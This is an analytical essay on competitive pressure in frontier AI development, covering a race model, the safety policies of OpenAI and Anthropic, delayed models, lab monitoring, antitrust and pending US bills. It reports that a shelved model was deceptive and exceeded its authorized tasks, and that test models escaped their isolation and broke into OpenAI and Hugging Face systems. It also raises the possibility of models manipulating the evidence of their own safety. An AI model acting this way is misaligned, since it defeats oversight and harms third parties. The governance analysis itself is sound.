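If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team. To catch up, the second team would have to set its safety level below the leader's by the full size of the lead. The leader can discourage this by setting its own safety level at the lead divided by e. If e is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 builds an AI with only a 30% chance of working.

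The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ at 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More rivals, more enmity and more knowledge usually raise the risk here. But when teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five therefore lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. When µ and e are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

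The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single, final race, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months and sell them alongside their rivals' systems. It also leaves out customers who avoid a bad product, regulators, and any way for teams to make binding promises. Its most useful result for judging real companies is that a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

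### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards its most dangerous models need. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

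Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. One weakness is that the third condition becomes easier to meet as rivals behave worse. If anybody can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second such model adds little to the overall risk, and a third adds less. Each company could reason this way until none had the original safeguard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the whole framework, so the clause may not last.

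The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The February 2026 revision removed that unconditional promise. Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

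The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its reasoning is close to the race model. If careful developers paused alone, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. An appendix lists what the company will do in particular circumstances.

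| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals at that level have strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

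None of these commitments covers a race in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but that is much weaker than a promise to pause. The first commitment also ends once the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead", much as the leader in the model becomes less cautious as its lead shrinks.

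The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to justify going ahead by arguing that rivals create similar risks anyway. If the company relies largely on that argument, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation.

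These clauses have already become relevant. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models, and said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold. The commitment for a clear leader would still not apply if a rival was about to reach the threshold too.

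### Models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

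So a bad test result can stop a release that a company has already planned, even when it has strong rivals. But these faults would have hurt OpenAI's customers, who don't want an agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions. Competition can strengthen a safeguard of that kind, as it can with reactors that lose money whenever they shut down. The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that pleased its customers but endangered other people. The delay was also short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

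Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI developers need to slow down, though he considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Although no incident had forced the delay, Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

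Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" whose American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. Anthropic's policy did not require the delay, which counts against the simplest reading of the race model. However, outsiders cannot tell how firm the November date was or what Anthropic would have gained by keeping to it.

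Other delays happened at about the same time. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this weakened its competitive position. When two leading companies slow down together, each loses less ground to the other than it would by slowing down alone. The race model doesn't cover simultaneous delays of this kind because its teams choose separately.

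Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would reward safety in a way that the model leaves out, but the evidence is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company setting this example also draws others into a faster race toward superintelligence, and that even the best current practice is inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

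### Checks on the agents that build AI

The companies also need friction in their own laboratories, where agents do a growing share of the work on new models. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in 2026, models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

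After this incident OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which required about 20% more computing, according to Constantin's August report. A rival with the same chips and no monitoring could therefore do about a fifth more work. In September OpenAI went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Ideally, these documents would be "safety cases", structured arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as a goal it has not yet reached.

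Anthropic's policy sets the goal of "eyes on everything". The company would record all critical AI development work. People could hardly read such records themselves, so AI would search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems, and training that departs from the company's published constitution.

Other agents therefore have to do most of the checking, but the time they spend on it is a poor measure of oversight. Suppose the share of agents' working time spent managing and checking other agents rises from a tenth to a fifth. At the six agent hours per employee hour reported in Anthropic's workforce study, supervision would rise from 0.6 to 1.2 hours per employee hour. Some of the added time may go to handing out tickets, as the project manager in the simulated software team did, without catching any errors. The reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the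 agents they check, so a better measure would be how many planted faults reach an employee who can stop them.

Anthropic's policy also notes that, at this level of automation, AI systems may do much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments, so if a model could deceive its developers, they would have to consider that it might have manipulated much of the evidence of its safety.

Under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. This slows the loop in which each model helps build the next, and a fixed delay has a larger effect as the loop speeds up. If a generation takes 12 weeks to build, a two-week wait cuts the number of generations in a year from 4.3 to 3.7. If agents shorten the work to four weeks, the same wait cuts it from 13 to 8.7. The real effect would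 be smaller because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and may lengthen the delay. The rule improves oversight only if people spend the two weeks testing the new model and can extend the wait when they find a problem.

### Agreements to slow down

If companies could agree on a common delay, none would fall behind the others, much as IEX's coil of fiber delays all incoming trades without changing their order. American antitrust law makes such agreements risky because a promise among competitors to hold back products can look like a cartel. A company that delays a model for its own reasons faces much less legal risk.

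The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement. Executives can say the same thing in public without having agreed on anything, but the suit may discourage them from discussing the details that a common delay would need, such as dates and thresholds.

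Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can share methods for testing models without agreeing on when to release them, and guidance could clarify that distinction. A joint promise to stop at the same point would carry more legal risk, but it would also do the most to change the race.

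OpenAI has moved toward common rules. In June 2026 it argued that democratic governments must set the rules rather than "private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day later, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. By October OpenAI also supported collective action among the leading developers, combined with government measures. Around early December it proposed a series of shared thresholds that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards work before continuing, and the first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI did not say where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass it.

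It also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict text, has changed over time, to give companies a common measure of progress. In the race model, this could be dangerous by itself, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut back on safety. But companies also need this information for an agreement to work, since none will wait at a threshold unless it can tell whether the others have reached it. Publishing progress is therefore safest when combined with a rule that makes everyone stop.

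### Bills that would bind every developer

A law could impose such a rule without competitors' agreement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the publication Transformer, compares three major proposals before the US Congress, none of which was law as of December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

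| Proposal | Further checks or delays | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | None beyond the common ones | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Acts at the point of release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

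The MONITOR Act's approval rule would put competing companies through the same check and make them all wait for approval. A company could no longer gain by skipping the check, though it could still gain if it were approved sooner than a rival. The wait would also do little to slow a company that uses its unreleased model to build the next one. Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit the pace of development itself. Its 18-month wait is long by the industry's own measure, because if AI has doubled the rate of progress, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before.

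The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Amodei and Mowshowitz both support liability but think liability alone cannot ensure safety. Amodei wants federal law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally. These assessments would cover the period before release, which an approval rule can miss. His other principles are testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier development as a whole. Anthropic would have to obey such a law but already follows parts of it voluntarily, so the law would impose on its rivals some burdens that Anthropic now bears alone.

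American law would leave some rivals free to continue. In the race model, a law that binds every American developer makes them behave more like one team, and how cautious they can be then depends on their lead over the nearest developer outside the law. Delaying them all by six weeks would not change their order, but it would cut their lead over Chinese developers by six weeks. Amodei therefore wants the United States to keep its export controls, which slow Chinese developers down, while seeking an understanding with China on AI safety.
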